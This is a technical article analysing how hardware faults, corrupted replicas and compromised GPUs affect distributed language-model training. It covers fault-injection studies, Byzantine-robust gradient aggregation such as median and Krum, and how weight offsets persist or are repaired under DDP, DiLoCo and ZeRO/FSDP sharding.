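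Different weights aren't necessarily worse. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on question-answering tasks, most defective machines produced models about as accurate as the one trained on healthy hardware. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if only the random seed had changed. But the loss spiked on some machines, and on one of them the spike came near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task. That model's final accuracy was zero, compared with 91% on healthy hardware.

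All of this ran on one machine at a time with tensor parallelism only, so D = 1 and no averaging across replicas diluted the errors. With 128 replicas, one of them faulty, a 5.1% error would become 0.04% of the average gradient if all the replicas' gradients were the same. If the gradients had equal norms but were at right angles to each other, their average would be much shorter than any one of them, and the error would be 0.45% of it. Both figures are small, but Ma and colleagues' result on drift suggests that small errors can still change where training ends up.

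Altenbernd and colleagues instead simulated faults on a single GPU, in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Only flips in a number's exponent measurably affected the loss. Faults in the forward pass did little lasting damage, but some faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity.

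The longest runs had 10,000 steps. In these runs, an injected fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

| Model | Final loss without faults | Final loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The faulty runs finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind the healthy ones, so each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. The team made these runs deliberately harsh by injecting faults far more often than they really occur and choosing the calculations and bit positions that did the most harm without producing NaNs. In a shorter test with one fault per 1,000 steps, the loss was the same as without faults. Ma and colleagues' measurements are a better guide to ordinary defects, while these experiments show what a rare but badly placed defect could do.

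*TrainSDC*, by Xia and colleagues, comes closest to a distributed test. Besides the small models described earlier, they trained Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B with data parallelism on six GPUs, injecting faults 813 times, about once per step. Corrupting ten values each time raised the final loss by 0.017 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen. Corrupting 100,000 values each time made both runs diverge, despite averaging over six replicas and clipping at norm 1.

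None of these studies tested how an error spreads across replicas. Ma's and Altenbernd's teams used only one replica, and Xia's used six but didn't vary the number. The studies therefore leave unmeasured how much safer a model is with 128 or 1,000 replicas than with six.

### Robust aggregation

The proof by Blanchard and colleagues covers only weighted sums, so the obvious response is to combine the gradients by a different rule. Suppose five replicas send gradients of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 1,000 for one weight.

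| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest values | 2.125 |
| Average of all five | 201.7 |
| Median | 2.5 |
| Krum | 2.5 |

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, the number u that minimises the sum of the distances |u − xᵢ| to all the values. The average minimises the sum of the squared distances, so a value far from the rest shifts it much more.

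Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each gradient as a whole by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the one with the lowest score. In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so each score uses two neighbours. The value 2.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the values 2 and 3 score 1.25, 1 scores 3.25, and 1,000 scores about two million. Krum leaves distant gradients out of each score because a rule that counted every distance would tolerate only one bad worker. With two or more, some could send remote gradients to shift the centre towards another bad worker's gradient. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so tolerating one bad worker takes at least five workers in total.

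#### What the rules guarantee

No such rule recovers the honest average exactly. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by a coefficient κ*. It is the largest possible squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the honest gradients' own variance (their mean squared distance from that average). For a plain average κ* is infinite. They restate a known limit, that κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule, and give the first proof that MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring gradients, has a finite κ*. For 128 workers with one bad one, their formulas give the following:

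| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.008 | – |
| Krum | 0.98 | 5.9 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 127 gradients | 0.03 | 1.3 |

Krum does poorly because its output is a single worker's gradient, which loses the benefit of averaging the rest.

These guarantees allow more error when honest workers' gradients disagree, and Chaubard and colleagues often measured poor agreement. Suppose 127 honest gradients all have norm 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their average has norm 0.089, and each gradient is about 1 away from it. The best possible guarantee, with κ* = 0.008, then allows an error of √0.008 × 1 = 0.089, which is as large as the honest average itself.

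This example is even further from meeting the condition in Krum's original proof. With 128 workers, the proof requires the typical distance between a worker's gradient and the true one to be less than a sixteenth of the true gradient's norm, but here it is about 11 times the norm. Blanchard and colleagues suggest larger batches to reduce the noise, but noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so each worker would need about 32,000 times as much text. The example overstates the noise, because real gradients are not all exactly at right angles and a replica in a large run averages over many sequences. Even so, the condition seems unlikely to hold in most language-model training.

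A separate weakness of the coordinate-wise median is that its error bound in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) grows with the square root of the number of weights, a factor of about 32,000 for a model with a billion weights. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

An adversary can exploit this gap. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites attacks from 2019 and 2020 that get past the standard robust aggregation rules. In general, a bad gradient within the normal spread of honest ones doesn't look unusual at any single step, but a consistent bias can add up over thousands of steps. Gorbunov and colleagues also cite a result that rules which ignore who sent each gradient can't get arbitrarily close to the best solution. More promising methods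 therefore carry information from step to step. For instance, each worker can send a running average of its gradients, which is less noisy. Robust aggregation is valuable because it limits an otherwise unlimited error, but a compromised replica can still do harm.

#### Why a reduce-scatter gets in the way

All these rules need each worker's gradient separately. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) notes that an all-reduce can in principle use operations other than addition. But the operation has to merge gradients as they pass between GPUs, as a sum or maximum can, which rules out medians. Once GPU 0 receives 220 for weight b, the separate gradients can't be recovered, because 220 could be 20 + 200 or 110 + 110. Gathering all the gradients in one place isn't realistic, because for a model with 405 billion weights, one replica's gradient takes 810 GB in 16-bit numbers, and 128 of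 them take over 100 TB.

Sharded training offers a way around this, because each owner needs only its own shard. The run could replace the reduce-scatter with an all-to-all, a collective in which every process sends different data to every other (*ZipCCL*, 2026). The owner would receive D separate versions of its shard's gradient and take the median for each weight. Each GPU would send and receive about as much data as in a ring reduce-scatter. Krum would also be possible, since squared distances between whole gradients are sums over shards and the owners could add up their parts. The separate versions would need extra memory. If several replicas share a server, traffic between servers would also increase, because the replicas' gradients could no longer be summed before leaving the server.

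Gorbunov and colleagues built something close to this. In their system, each participant combines its slice using the CenteredClip rule, which limits how far any one gradient can pull the result. To catch a participant that combines its slice wrongly, the others test the result along a random direction chosen afterwards, which takes only a few numbers per participant. Randomly chosen validators also recompute other participants' gradients. For n participants and d weights, each participant's communication grows as d + n², and with 128 participants n² is only 16,384. They tested the system on an image classifier and on ALBERT-large, a small language model. In the ALBERT test, almost half of the participants were malicious.

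But their participants each hold the whole model and can all read the training data. In a run with tensor or pipeline parallelism, recomputing one replica's gradient would occupy as many GPUs as the replica itself. With hybrid sharding, the GPUs in a server add up their gradients before the servers exchange anything, so a robust rule between servers would have to treat each server as one worker. Chen and Zhu's run had four servers, one fewer than Krum needs.

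A median can also be found from sums alone. The method in *Giskard* (2026) repeatedly picks a trial value for each weight, counts how many participants' values are at or below it, and narrows the range. Cryptographic checks ensure that each participant adds only zero or one to a count, so a bad participant can change it by at most one. Because counts are sums, a reduce-scatter could deliver them to a shard's owner. With 16-bit gradients, this would take about 16 rounds and, for 128 replicas, roughly eight times the traffic of an ordinary reduce-scatter. However, GPU communication libraries don't have the cryptographic checks, so a compromised GPU in a ring could change a partial count by any amount.

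No one seems to have published a test of a robust aggregation rule inside ZeRO or FSDP on a large language model. The experiments in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, for instance, used handwritten digits, a synthetic problem and a model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Large runs still sum their gradients, and engineers rely on detecting faulty hardware instead.

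## Replicated weights: how one copy drifts and when it is resynchronised

Under plain data parallelism, if one replica stores a weight of 0.8 where the others have 0.3, the others keep their 0.3.

Applying the same update to every replica does not correct one whose weights already differ, because the update preserves the offset. According to *The Life of a Token*, applying the same update on every accelerator ensures that the replicas remain identical, and according to *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025), the shared gradient keeps the workers consistent. Both claims hold only if the replicas were identical to begin with.

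The training framework PyTorch implements plain data parallelism in a module called DistributedDataParallel (DDP). According to PyTorch's design note *Distributed Data Parallel*, DDP copies the weights of process 0 (rank 0) to all the other processes once, during setup. It doesn't repeat this during training, and the documentation inside PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.parallel.distributed* states that "Parameters are never broadcast between processes." DDP assumes that every process's optimizer changes the weights in the same way, and doesn't check this.

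By default, DDP copies rank 0's buffers to all the other ranks at every iteration, which it doesn't do for weights. Buffers are numbers that a model stores but doesn't train, such as running statistics of its activations. The copying overwrites a corrupted buffer on rank 5 but spreads one on rank 0.

### Why training doesn't pull the bad copy back

A model that trains alone tends to correct a wrong weight, because the gradient at the wrong value points back towards a better one. In a data-parallel run, the replica with the wrong weight applies the average gradient of all D replicas rather than its own alone.

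As an example, take the quadratic loss L(w) = (h/2)·(w − w*)², where w* is the value of the weight that minimises the loss and h is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of w*. The gradient is h·(w − w*). Suppose D − 1 healthy copies have the value w and one bad copy has w + δ.

Healthy copies' gradient: h·(w − w*)

Bad copy's gradient: h·(w + δ − w*)

Average: h·(w − w* + δ/D)

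Every copy subtracts the learning rate η times this average, so the bad copy stays exactly δ away from the rest. All of them stop moving when the average is zero, which happens at these values:

Healthy copies: w* − δ/D

Bad copy: w* + δ·(1 − 1/D)

With D = 64 and δ = 0.64, the healthy copies settle 0.01 below the optimum and the bad one 0.63 above it. The 63 healthy copies' gradients of −0.01h then sum to −0.63h, which cancels the bad copy's 0.63h. If all the copies were at the optimum before the error, the bad one has recovered only 0.01 of its 0.64 error, and each healthy copy has moved 0.01 away from the optimum.

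The constant offset doesn't depend on the quadratic loss. It holds for any loss, and for Adam as well as plain gradient descent, provided that all replicas have the same optimizer state and that the update depends on the gradients but not on the weight itself. With δ fixed, the average gradient is exactly the gradient of

F(w) = [(D − 1)·L(w) + L(w + δ)] / D.

The run is therefore minimising the average loss of 63 good models and one bad one, with the gap between them held fixed.

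### Weight decay removes the offset slowly

AdamW breaks the last of those conditions, because it also shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) writes this kind of step as

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w + η·d,

where λ is the decay coefficient and d is the direction that the optimizer computes from the gradients. Since d is the same for every copy, an offset of δ becomes (1 − ηλ)·δ after one step. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, and the offset takes about 33,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, from 0.64 to 0.24. The healthy copies' displacement of δ/D shrinks along with it.

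Whether 33,000 steps is long depends on the run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company Poolside trained its Laguna XS.2 model on more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at 24 million per step. That is about 1.25 million steps, enough for decay to erase an offset that appeared early. But learning rates fall towards the end of training, which slows the decay. Poolside trained the base model on its last 200 billion tokens, about 8,300 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000025 or less. With λ = 0.1, an offset that appeared at the start of that phase would keep about 98% or more of its size to the end.

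In a run that stores its weights only in BF16, weight decay may have no effect. For example, 0.3008 times 0.99997 rounds back to 0.3008 in BF16.

### Where real networks depart from the quadratic

A large offset can put the bad replica where the loss looks nothing like a parabola. Its gradient there might be close to zero or enormous, so the healthy copies could move by much less or much more than δ/D. Weights also interact, so if one weight is wrong in one replica, the shared gradient adjusts thousands of others in all the replicas to compensate. Real training also never quite settles, because every batch is different. None of this changes δ, since all the copies still move by the same amount.

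The quadratic is most misleading about what happens after a repair. On a quadratic, the healthy copies return to w* once someone overwrites the bad one, and the fault has no lasting effect. Small passing errors would also leave a healthy and a faulty model at the same w*, which doesn't match the drift that Ma and colleagues measured on defective machines. The team suggests that the errors push the models towards different local minima (places where the loss is low). Altenbernd and colleagues also saw lasting divergence of the weights after some of their simulated faults. These were accidental or simulated faults in single-replica runs, but the finding probably extends to replicated training. Overwriting a bad copy makes the replicas agree again, though not necessarily on the weights that an undisturbed run would have reached.

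### Drift without a faulty GPU

Replicas can also have different optimizer states, and then the offset grows. Poolside periodically compares hashes of the weights across replicas, a check much like Adept's checksums. One mismatch came from its own checkpointing software, which had silently converted some numbers in the optimizer's saved state. Rank 0 had its β factors in 64-bit precision, while every other rank had them in 32-bit. In 32 bits, 0.9 is stored as about 0.899999976, so rank 0 computed slightly different averages from the same gradients at every step.

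The hash checks also caught replicas that disagreed without a software error of that kind. Poolside's optimizer, Muon, performs a series of matrix multiplications for each update, and some of these didn't always give the same result on every replica. The engineers had to make these calculations deterministic.

How far such differences accumulate depends on whether they keep the same sign. If one copy's update is off by b in the same direction at every step, the offset grows to n·b after n steps, until weight decay stops it at b/(ηλ), or about 33,000·b with the values above. If the differences are random, with typical size s, the offset grows only as s·√n and levels off around s/√(2ηλ), or about 130·s. Rounding differences are mostly random, which may be why this drift is slow and, as Poolside found, hard to debug.

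### What overwrites a bad copy

The simplest fix is a broadcast, in which one replica sends its weights to all the others. If the source is a healthy replica, all 64 copies in the example restart at 0.01 below the optimum. With a steady gradient, Adam moves a weight by about one learning rate per step, so closing that gap takes roughly 33 steps.

If the bad replica is the source, all 64 copies become 0.63 too high. Because they share the error, every gradient points back towards w*, and the optimizer treats the error like any other training error. If the weight moves by one learning rate per step, training can remove the error in about 2,100 steps, whereas weight decay removes less than two thirds of an offset confined to one replica in 33,000 steps. The model is worse in the meantime, and recovery depends on the curvature h, because hardly any gradient pulls the weight back where h is close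 to zero.

A replacement machine can also copy its weights from another replica, as in *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This erases the offset if the machine that left was the bad one. If the new machine copies the bad replica, there are two bad copies. With k bad copies out of D, the healthy ones settle at w* − kδ/D and the bad ones at w* + δ·(1 − k/D), so two bad copies in 64 would leave the healthy ones 0.02 too low.

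### When the bad copy writes the checkpoint

Restarting from a checkpoint also makes all replicas equal, but the weights they receive depend on which replica wrote it. In PyTorch's tutorial *Getting Started with Distributed Data Parallel* (Li, 2019), rank 0 saves the model and every process loads that one file, which avoids writing the same data many times. Li's justification is that all replicas should have the same weights anyway. Poolside, which trained its larger Laguna model on 6,144 GPUs, does much the same. The servers of a single replica split the writing, and at a restart one replica reads the checkpoint and sends the weights to the rest.

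| What the replicas load | Offset was in another replica | Offset was in the writer |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's checkpoint, from before the error | Erased | Erased |
| The writer's checkpoint, from after the error | Erased | Every replica gets it |
| Each replica's own saved copy | Stays in that replica | Stays in the writer |

Suppose rank 0 writes the checkpoints in the example with 64 replicas. If the offset is in rank 5, the file contains the healthy value, 0.01 below the optimum, and a restart repairs rank 5. If the offset is in rank 0, the file contains the value 0.63 above the optimum, and a restart loads it into all 64 replicas. Engineers who restart because something looks wrong can therefore spread the error. Comparing the replicas afterwards would not detect it, because all the copies match.

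An increase in loss after the restart might reveal the offset. Before the restart, the extra loss caused by the offset, averaged over the replicas, is (h/2)·δ²·(D − 1)/D². Afterwards it is (h/2)·δ²·(1 − 1/D)², which is larger by a factor of D − 1, or 63 here. If h is small, even this larger amount could be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between batches.

The copy saved in the checkpoint matters even if the run never restarts, because the last checkpoint is the finished model. An offset in rank 5 reaches that model only through the 0.01 by which it shifted the other copies. Rank 0 writes the checkpoint, so an offset there goes into the finished model in full, with no further training to correct it. Averaging checkpoints helps a little. Poolside made the final base version of Laguna XS.2 from a weighted average of its ten most recent checkpoints, which would dilute an offset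 that appeared only in the last few, but not one already present in all ten.

If accidental faults occur in replicas at random, one offset in 64 falls in the writer. That figure doesn't apply to an adversary, whose access to a particular machine may not be random.

### Averaging the weights themselves

Some training methods resynchronise the weights routinely. In local SGD, each replica trains on its own gradients for H steps, then the replicas average their weights. The method suits clusters connected by slow links because the replicas exchange data only once every H steps.

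Between synchronisations, a replica with an offset can partly correct itself, because it applies its own gradient. With plain gradient descent on the quadratic, the offset shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh per step. Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003 can remove at most roughly 0.15 in 500 steps. Whatever is left, call it δ again, then enters the average:

[(D − 1)·w + (w + δ)] / D = w + δ/D

Every replica now has the same weights, which are off by δ/D. Training can reduce this shared error.

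*Agora*, whose system also averages weights, measures how much each weight varied between replicas in snapshots taken every 500 steps. When averaging failed for part of the model, the variation there spiked, and the next successful averaging removed the spike. The spikes had no measurable effect on the training loss. But they came from replicas that had trained normally for longer than planned without averaging, and a corrupted weight could differ much more from the other replicas' copies.

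#### What an outer optimizer does to an offset

The best-known recent method of this family is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained small language models with eight replicas, synchronising once every 500 steps. Instead of adopting the average directly, DiLoCo treats the distance that the replicas have moved as a kind of gradient and passes it to a second optimizer. If θ is the shared starting point and θᵢ is where replica i ended up, the steps, which *SNOO* (2025) sets out in full, are:

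Δ = average of (θ − θᵢ)

b ← μ·b + Δ

θ ← θ − α·(μ·b + Δ)

This is Nesterov momentum, where the buffer b accumulates earlier movements, α is the outer learning rate and μ is the outer momentum. All the replicas then continue from the new θ. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that setting α = 1 and μ = 0 reduces the update to plain averaging. Douillard and colleagues found that the outer optimizer did poorly without momentum, and settled on α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

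An offset δ in one replica's weights changes Δ by −δ/D. At the first synchronisation this shifts θ by α·(1 + μ)·δ/D, which is 1.33·δ/D. The error also stays in b, so later synchronisations add 0.57·δ/D, then 0.51·δ/D, and so on. Without any correction, the total is

α/(1 − μ) · δ/D = 7·δ/D.

With eight replicas, every copy would end up with seven eighths of the original offset, but training normally reduces this error. The table shows the error in the shared weights for D = 8 and an offset of 0.64 at the first synchronisation, both without correction by training and with training that removes half of the shared error between synchronisations.

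| Synchronisation | Averaging, no correction | DiLoCo, no correction | Averaging, half corrected | DiLoCo, half corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.106 |
| 2nd | 0.080 | 0.152 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| 3rd | 0.080 | 0.193 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 5th | 0.080 | 0.262 | 0.005 | −0.023 |
| In the long run | 0.080 | 0.560 | 0 | 0 |

For weights that the data constrain well, the momentum makes little difference beyond a small overshoot. For weights with almost no curvature, it multiplies the lasting error by seven. DiLoCo uses the momentum because it produced better models, and its experiments did not involve corrupted weights.

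Averaging the weights doesn't repair Adam's running averages. Each replica keeps its own and never sends them to the others, according to *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026). With β₂ = 0.999, about 61% of an error in v remains after 500 steps, when the next synchronisation takes place. The separation also has an advantage, because if v becomes infinite in one replica, that replica practically stops learning but the others keep learning.

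A replica can also miss a synchronisation. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped replicas' contributions, and a dropped replica kept training from its own weights. An offset in that replica's weights would last another 500 steps but wouldn't enter that round's average. Even when each contribution had a 50% chance of being dropped, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.1%.

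#### It matters who holds the shared copy

The calculation above assumes that θ itself is correct. *SNOO* describes a version in which each worker applies the outer update itself and the all-reduce carries only Δ. If every worker also stores its own θ, this is plain data parallelism with one update every H local steps. Suppose one worker's θ is off by δ, and local training removes a fraction c of any error in H steps. That worker sends a movement of c·(θ + δ − w*), the others send c·(θ − w*), and all of them apply the same average, so δ stays constant, as in the earlier derivation with c in place of h. Weight decay doesn't shrink δ either, because it acts during the local steps and reaches θ only through the shared Δ.

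The offset disappears if the workers receive θ instead of computing it. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), every replica receives the updated shared model and replaces its own weights with it. Two descriptions of the same algorithm can therefore differ on whether an offset persists, depending on whether the workers receive weights or changes to weights.

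Several newer variants relax the synchronisation. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the number of steps between synchronisations, which changes how long an offset can last. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tests averaging between pairs of workers instead of across all of them. With well-chosen pairs and no outer optimizer, an offset of 0.64 in one of eight workers would become 0.32 in two, then 0.16 in four and 0.08 in all eight.

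Eager DiLoCo avoids waiting for the network by having each replica use the previous round's average Δ, adjusted by the change in the replica's own movement divided by D (*Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, 2026). Because this adjustment differs between replicas, they can drift apart over time (*LACCO*, 2026). Some disagreement is then normal, so checking whether hashes match exactly can no longer identify a corrupted copy.

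Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo*, published in April 2026, goes furthest in letting replicas run independently. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights and merges the replicas' weights in 24 fragments, one per step. It sends each merged fragment back to the replicas, which overwrite their own copies. An offset in one replica therefore lasts only about 24 steps before the syncer's version replaces it.

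The share of the offset in the syncer's version depends on how many replicas report in time. The syncer can merge with as few as one, and it weights each replica by the amount of text it has processed. The merge includes about an eighth of the offset if all eight replicas report and have processed equal amounts of text, but all of it if only the bad replica reports. When the team allowed single-replica merges with no extra wait, most merges used only one replica, and the models were also worse. The team recommends a short waiting period, which brings more replicas into each merge.

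The paper's claim that a hardware failure stays within one replica refers to replicas that stop or slow down. Its tests simulated failures by removing chips from the run. A replica that keeps running with wrong weights still sends its data on time, and the syncer merges it.

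## Sharded weights with a single owner: ZeRO and FSDP

Like Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer, ZeRO and FSDP overwrite the GPUs' copies of a weight with an authoritative value, but they do it within every training step and without a central program. The value comes from the weight's owner, the only GPU that stores its master copy and Adam averages.

A GPU usually owns a small slice of every layer. FSDP2, the current version of FSDP, cuts each weight matrix into blocks of rows, one per GPU, according to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024). With 64 GPUs, each owns 64 rows of a 4,096-row matrix. A GPU with faulty optimizer arithmetic can therefore damage some rows of every matrix in the model.

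### One weight through a step

ZeRO has three stages, each sharding more of the data than the one before. The memory figures below are from Rajbhandari and colleagues, for a model with 7.5 billion weights on 64 GPUs.

| | Replication | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the master weight and Adam averages | Every GPU | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Who receives the averaged gradient | Every GPU | Owner or every GPU, depending on the software | Owner | Owner |
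| Who updates the weight | Every GPU | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Who keeps the weight between steps | Every GPU | Every GPU | Every GPU | Owner |
| Memory per GPU | 120 GB | 31.4 GB | 16.6 GB | 1.9 GB |

NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* gives a worked example of stage 1 with 16 weights on four GPUs. GPU 2 owns weights 8 to 11, counting from zero. For weight 9, the step goes as follows:

1. All four GPUs have a 16-bit working copy of weight 9, and each computes a gradient for it.
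2. A reduce-scatter gives GPU 2 the averaged gradient for weights 8 to 11. The other 12 entries in its gradient buffer are leftovers that the optimizer ignores.
3. GPU 2 updates its 32-bit master weight.
4. GPU 2 rounds the result to 16 bits and writes it into its buffer of working copies.
5. An all-gather fills every GPU's buffer with all 16 new weights.

With 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients, this optimizer uses 6 + 12/d bytes per weight on each of d GPUs, compared with 18 bytes without sharding. The 12 bytes hold the master weight and the two Adam averages, which are split across the d GPUs, so the whole run has exactly one copy of each.

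At stage 2, each GPU also frees the gradients of weights it doesn't own after the reduction, which doesn't affect a wrong weight. Stage 3 is equivalent to FSDP's full sharding. It gathers every layer twice per step, which increases total traffic by 50%.

### Where a wrong weight goes

Suppose weight 9 should be 0.3, but GPU 2's master weight becomes 0.8 between two steps. At stages 1 and 2, the next forward and backward passes are correct on every GPU because the working copies still hold 0.3. Then GPU 2 subtracts an update of 0.0001 from 0.8 and rounds the result to 0.8008, and the all-gather delivers 0.8008 to all four GPUs.

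If GPU 1's working copy becomes 0.8 instead, GPU 1 uses it for the rest of the step. The all-gather then overwrites it with the correct value from GPU 2. An error in GPU 2's working copy also disappears, because GPU 2 rebuilds that copy from the master weight.

The all-gather therefore carries the wrong weight itself, with its full error, whereas the reduce-scatter carries only gradients. When GPU 1 computes with 0.8, GPU 2 receives a slightly wrong average gradient, but never the 0.8 itself. GPU 1's gradients for the other 15 weights are probably off too, so all four owners make slightly wrong updates.

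Link faults also do less lasting damage when weights are sharded. Plain replication does not repair a split like the one Elsen and colleagues found, where a third of the machines differed from the rest. If the same fault hits an all-gather of weights, some GPUs have a wrong working copy for one step, and the next all-gather replaces it.

| Error in weight 9 | Stages 1 and 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
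| Owner's master weight | Reaches all GPUs after the next update | Reaches all GPUs at the next all-gather in FSDP2 |
| Another GPU's working copy | Stays there until the all-gather after the update | Stays there until that GPU discards the copy |
| Value the owner sends, with the master weight correct | Affects all GPUs for one step | Affects all GPUs until they gather a correct value |

#### How long a gathered copy lasts

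At stage 3 the timing depends on the software. *SS-HSDP* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that FSDP2 rounds the owner's 32-bit shard to 16 bits again before each forward and backward pass. A wrong master weight can therefore reach the other GPUs mid-step. If the weight changes between the two passes, all the GPUs run the forward pass with 0.3 and the backward pass with 0.8. The weight's own gradient is still right, because in a matrix multiplication it depends on the layer's input and the gradient from later layers. But the gradient passed back to earlier layers is wrong.

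NVIDIA's *Megatron-FSDP*, another implementation of full sharding, keeps the rounded shard for all the microbatches of a step, according to Xiang and colleagues. So an error in the master weight reaches the other GPUs only after the next update. But an error in the rounded shard reaches all of them at every gather until the owner rebuilds the shard from the master weight.

A gathered copy on another GPU normally lasts for one pass through the layer. PyTorch has a setting that changes this:

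| After the forward pass | Where the backward pass gets the weights | Possible reach of an error in one GPU's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the copy (default for most layers) | All the owners | One pass on that GPU |
| Keep the copy | The GPU's own memory | Both passes on that GPU |
| Split the copy over a smaller group, such as one server | The GPUs in that group | The backward pass on every GPU in the group |

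In the third case, each GPU in a server of eight keeps an eighth of the gathered weights, and the server reassembles them for the backward pass. If one of these temporary pieces is corrupted, all eight GPUs compute with it, while the other servers are unaffected. The owner's value stays correct.

Some weights stay gathered even under full sharding. *TorchTitan* keeps the final block gathered because the backward pass needs it again immediately. Megatron-FSDP never shards modules that are not on its list of units to shard, so a wrong working copy of such a weight lasts longer.

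The difference matters most when a step has several microbatches. With eight microbatches, FSDP2 by default gathers each layer 16 times per step, so an error in one gathered copy affects at most one microbatch on that GPU. In ZeRO stages 1 and 2, each GPU uses the same working copy for all eight.

#### Errors that reach other weights

In newer number formats, an error in one weight can change the working copies of others. In the MXFP8 format that Xiang and colleagues use, each weight has 8 bits, and a block of 32 × 32 weights shares one scale, a power of two. A wrong scale makes all 1,024 weights too large or too small by at least a factor of two, and every GPU that gathers the block gets this error until the owner recomputes the scale. A very large error in one master weight can also raise the block's scale, so that the other 1,023 weights are rounded more coarsely while the error lasts.

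Many new optimizers need the gradient of an entire layer, not just the owner's shard, to update any single weight, according to NVIDIA's *Layer-wise distributed optimizer*. In SS-HSDP's version of Muon, one GPU collects the pieces of a matrix from their owners, does the matrix calculation and returns the results, which the owners apply to their master weights. If that GPU makes an error, every owner of that matrix can store a wrong value, even though their own hardware is sound.

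### Why training corrects a single owner's error

Under replication, the gradient hardly corrects a single bad copy, because most replicas compute it at the correct value. With a single owner, every replica computes its gradient at the wrong value. In the quadratic example, where the loss is (h/2)·(w − w*)², suppose the owner's weight was at the optimum w* and an error moves it to w* + δ. The all-gather gives every GPU that value:

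Each replica's gradient: h·δ

Average over D replicas: h·δ

Offset after one update: δ − ηh·δ = (1 − ηh)·δ

Offset after t updates: δ·(1 − ηh)ᵗ

Adding replicas neither dilutes the error nor slows its correction. With δ = 0.64 and ηh = 0.1, an error of about 0.003 remains after 50 steps. The table compares this with the previous section's 64 replicated copies, one of which starts with the same error. The replicated columns show how far the healthy copies are from the optimum and how far the bad copy is from the rest.

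| Steps since the error | Single owner: error in every copy | Replication: bad copy's offset | Replication: error in the 63 healthy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | −0.007 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.64 | −0.009 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.64 | −0.010 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.64 | −0.010 |

When each weight shard has a single owner, a corrupted shard affects every worker at once, but training can correct it. With replicated weights, the error stays in one replica and persists. At first, the average extra loss is 64 times as large with a single owner as with replication. It falls below that of the replicated run after about 20 steps, and after about 340 steps the replicated run has accumulated more extra loss. The early jump in loss also makes the error easier to notice.

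Real training is likely to be slower. With Adam, removing a similar error took about 2,100 steps in the earlier broadcast example.

If the working copy on one GPU out of 64 has an offset of 0.64 for one step, the owner's weight moves by ηh·δ/D, or 0.001, in the wrong direction, and training then removes this error too. If the copy goes wrong in the same way at every step, the all-gather repairs it each time, but the owner's weight settles 0.01 below the optimum, as the healthy copies do under replication.

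Errors in the owner's Adam averages also become easier to correct. In the earlier example, an error in m faded but left one replica's weight 0.009 too low. With a single owner, every replica gets the low weight, and their gradients push it back up. An infinite v is worse, however, because it freezes the only master weight for the whole run.

### When training doesn't correct the error

If the loss hardly depends on a weight, h is close to zero and training does little to correct the weight. Halving the offset takes seven steps at ηh = 0.1 but about 693,000 at ηh = 0.000001. Adam enlarges small gradients, but also their noise. In a completely flat direction, only weight decay shrinks the offset, at the same slow rate as under replication. A wrong weight there does little harm on the training text but may matter on kinds of text that are rare in the training data.

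Training also fails to remove the error if the owner keeps reintroducing it. Suppose a defect adds b to the owner's weight at every step. The offset grows until the correction balances it, at b/(ηh), or 10·b in the example. If the owner instead resets the weight to the same wrong value every step, the offset never shrinks, however strongly the gradients oppose it. Other weights then adapt to the wrong value, so correcting it later can raise the loss for a while. A persistent defect can behave this way, unlike a one-off hardware error, and a compromised owner can write values that don't follow the optimizer's update rule.

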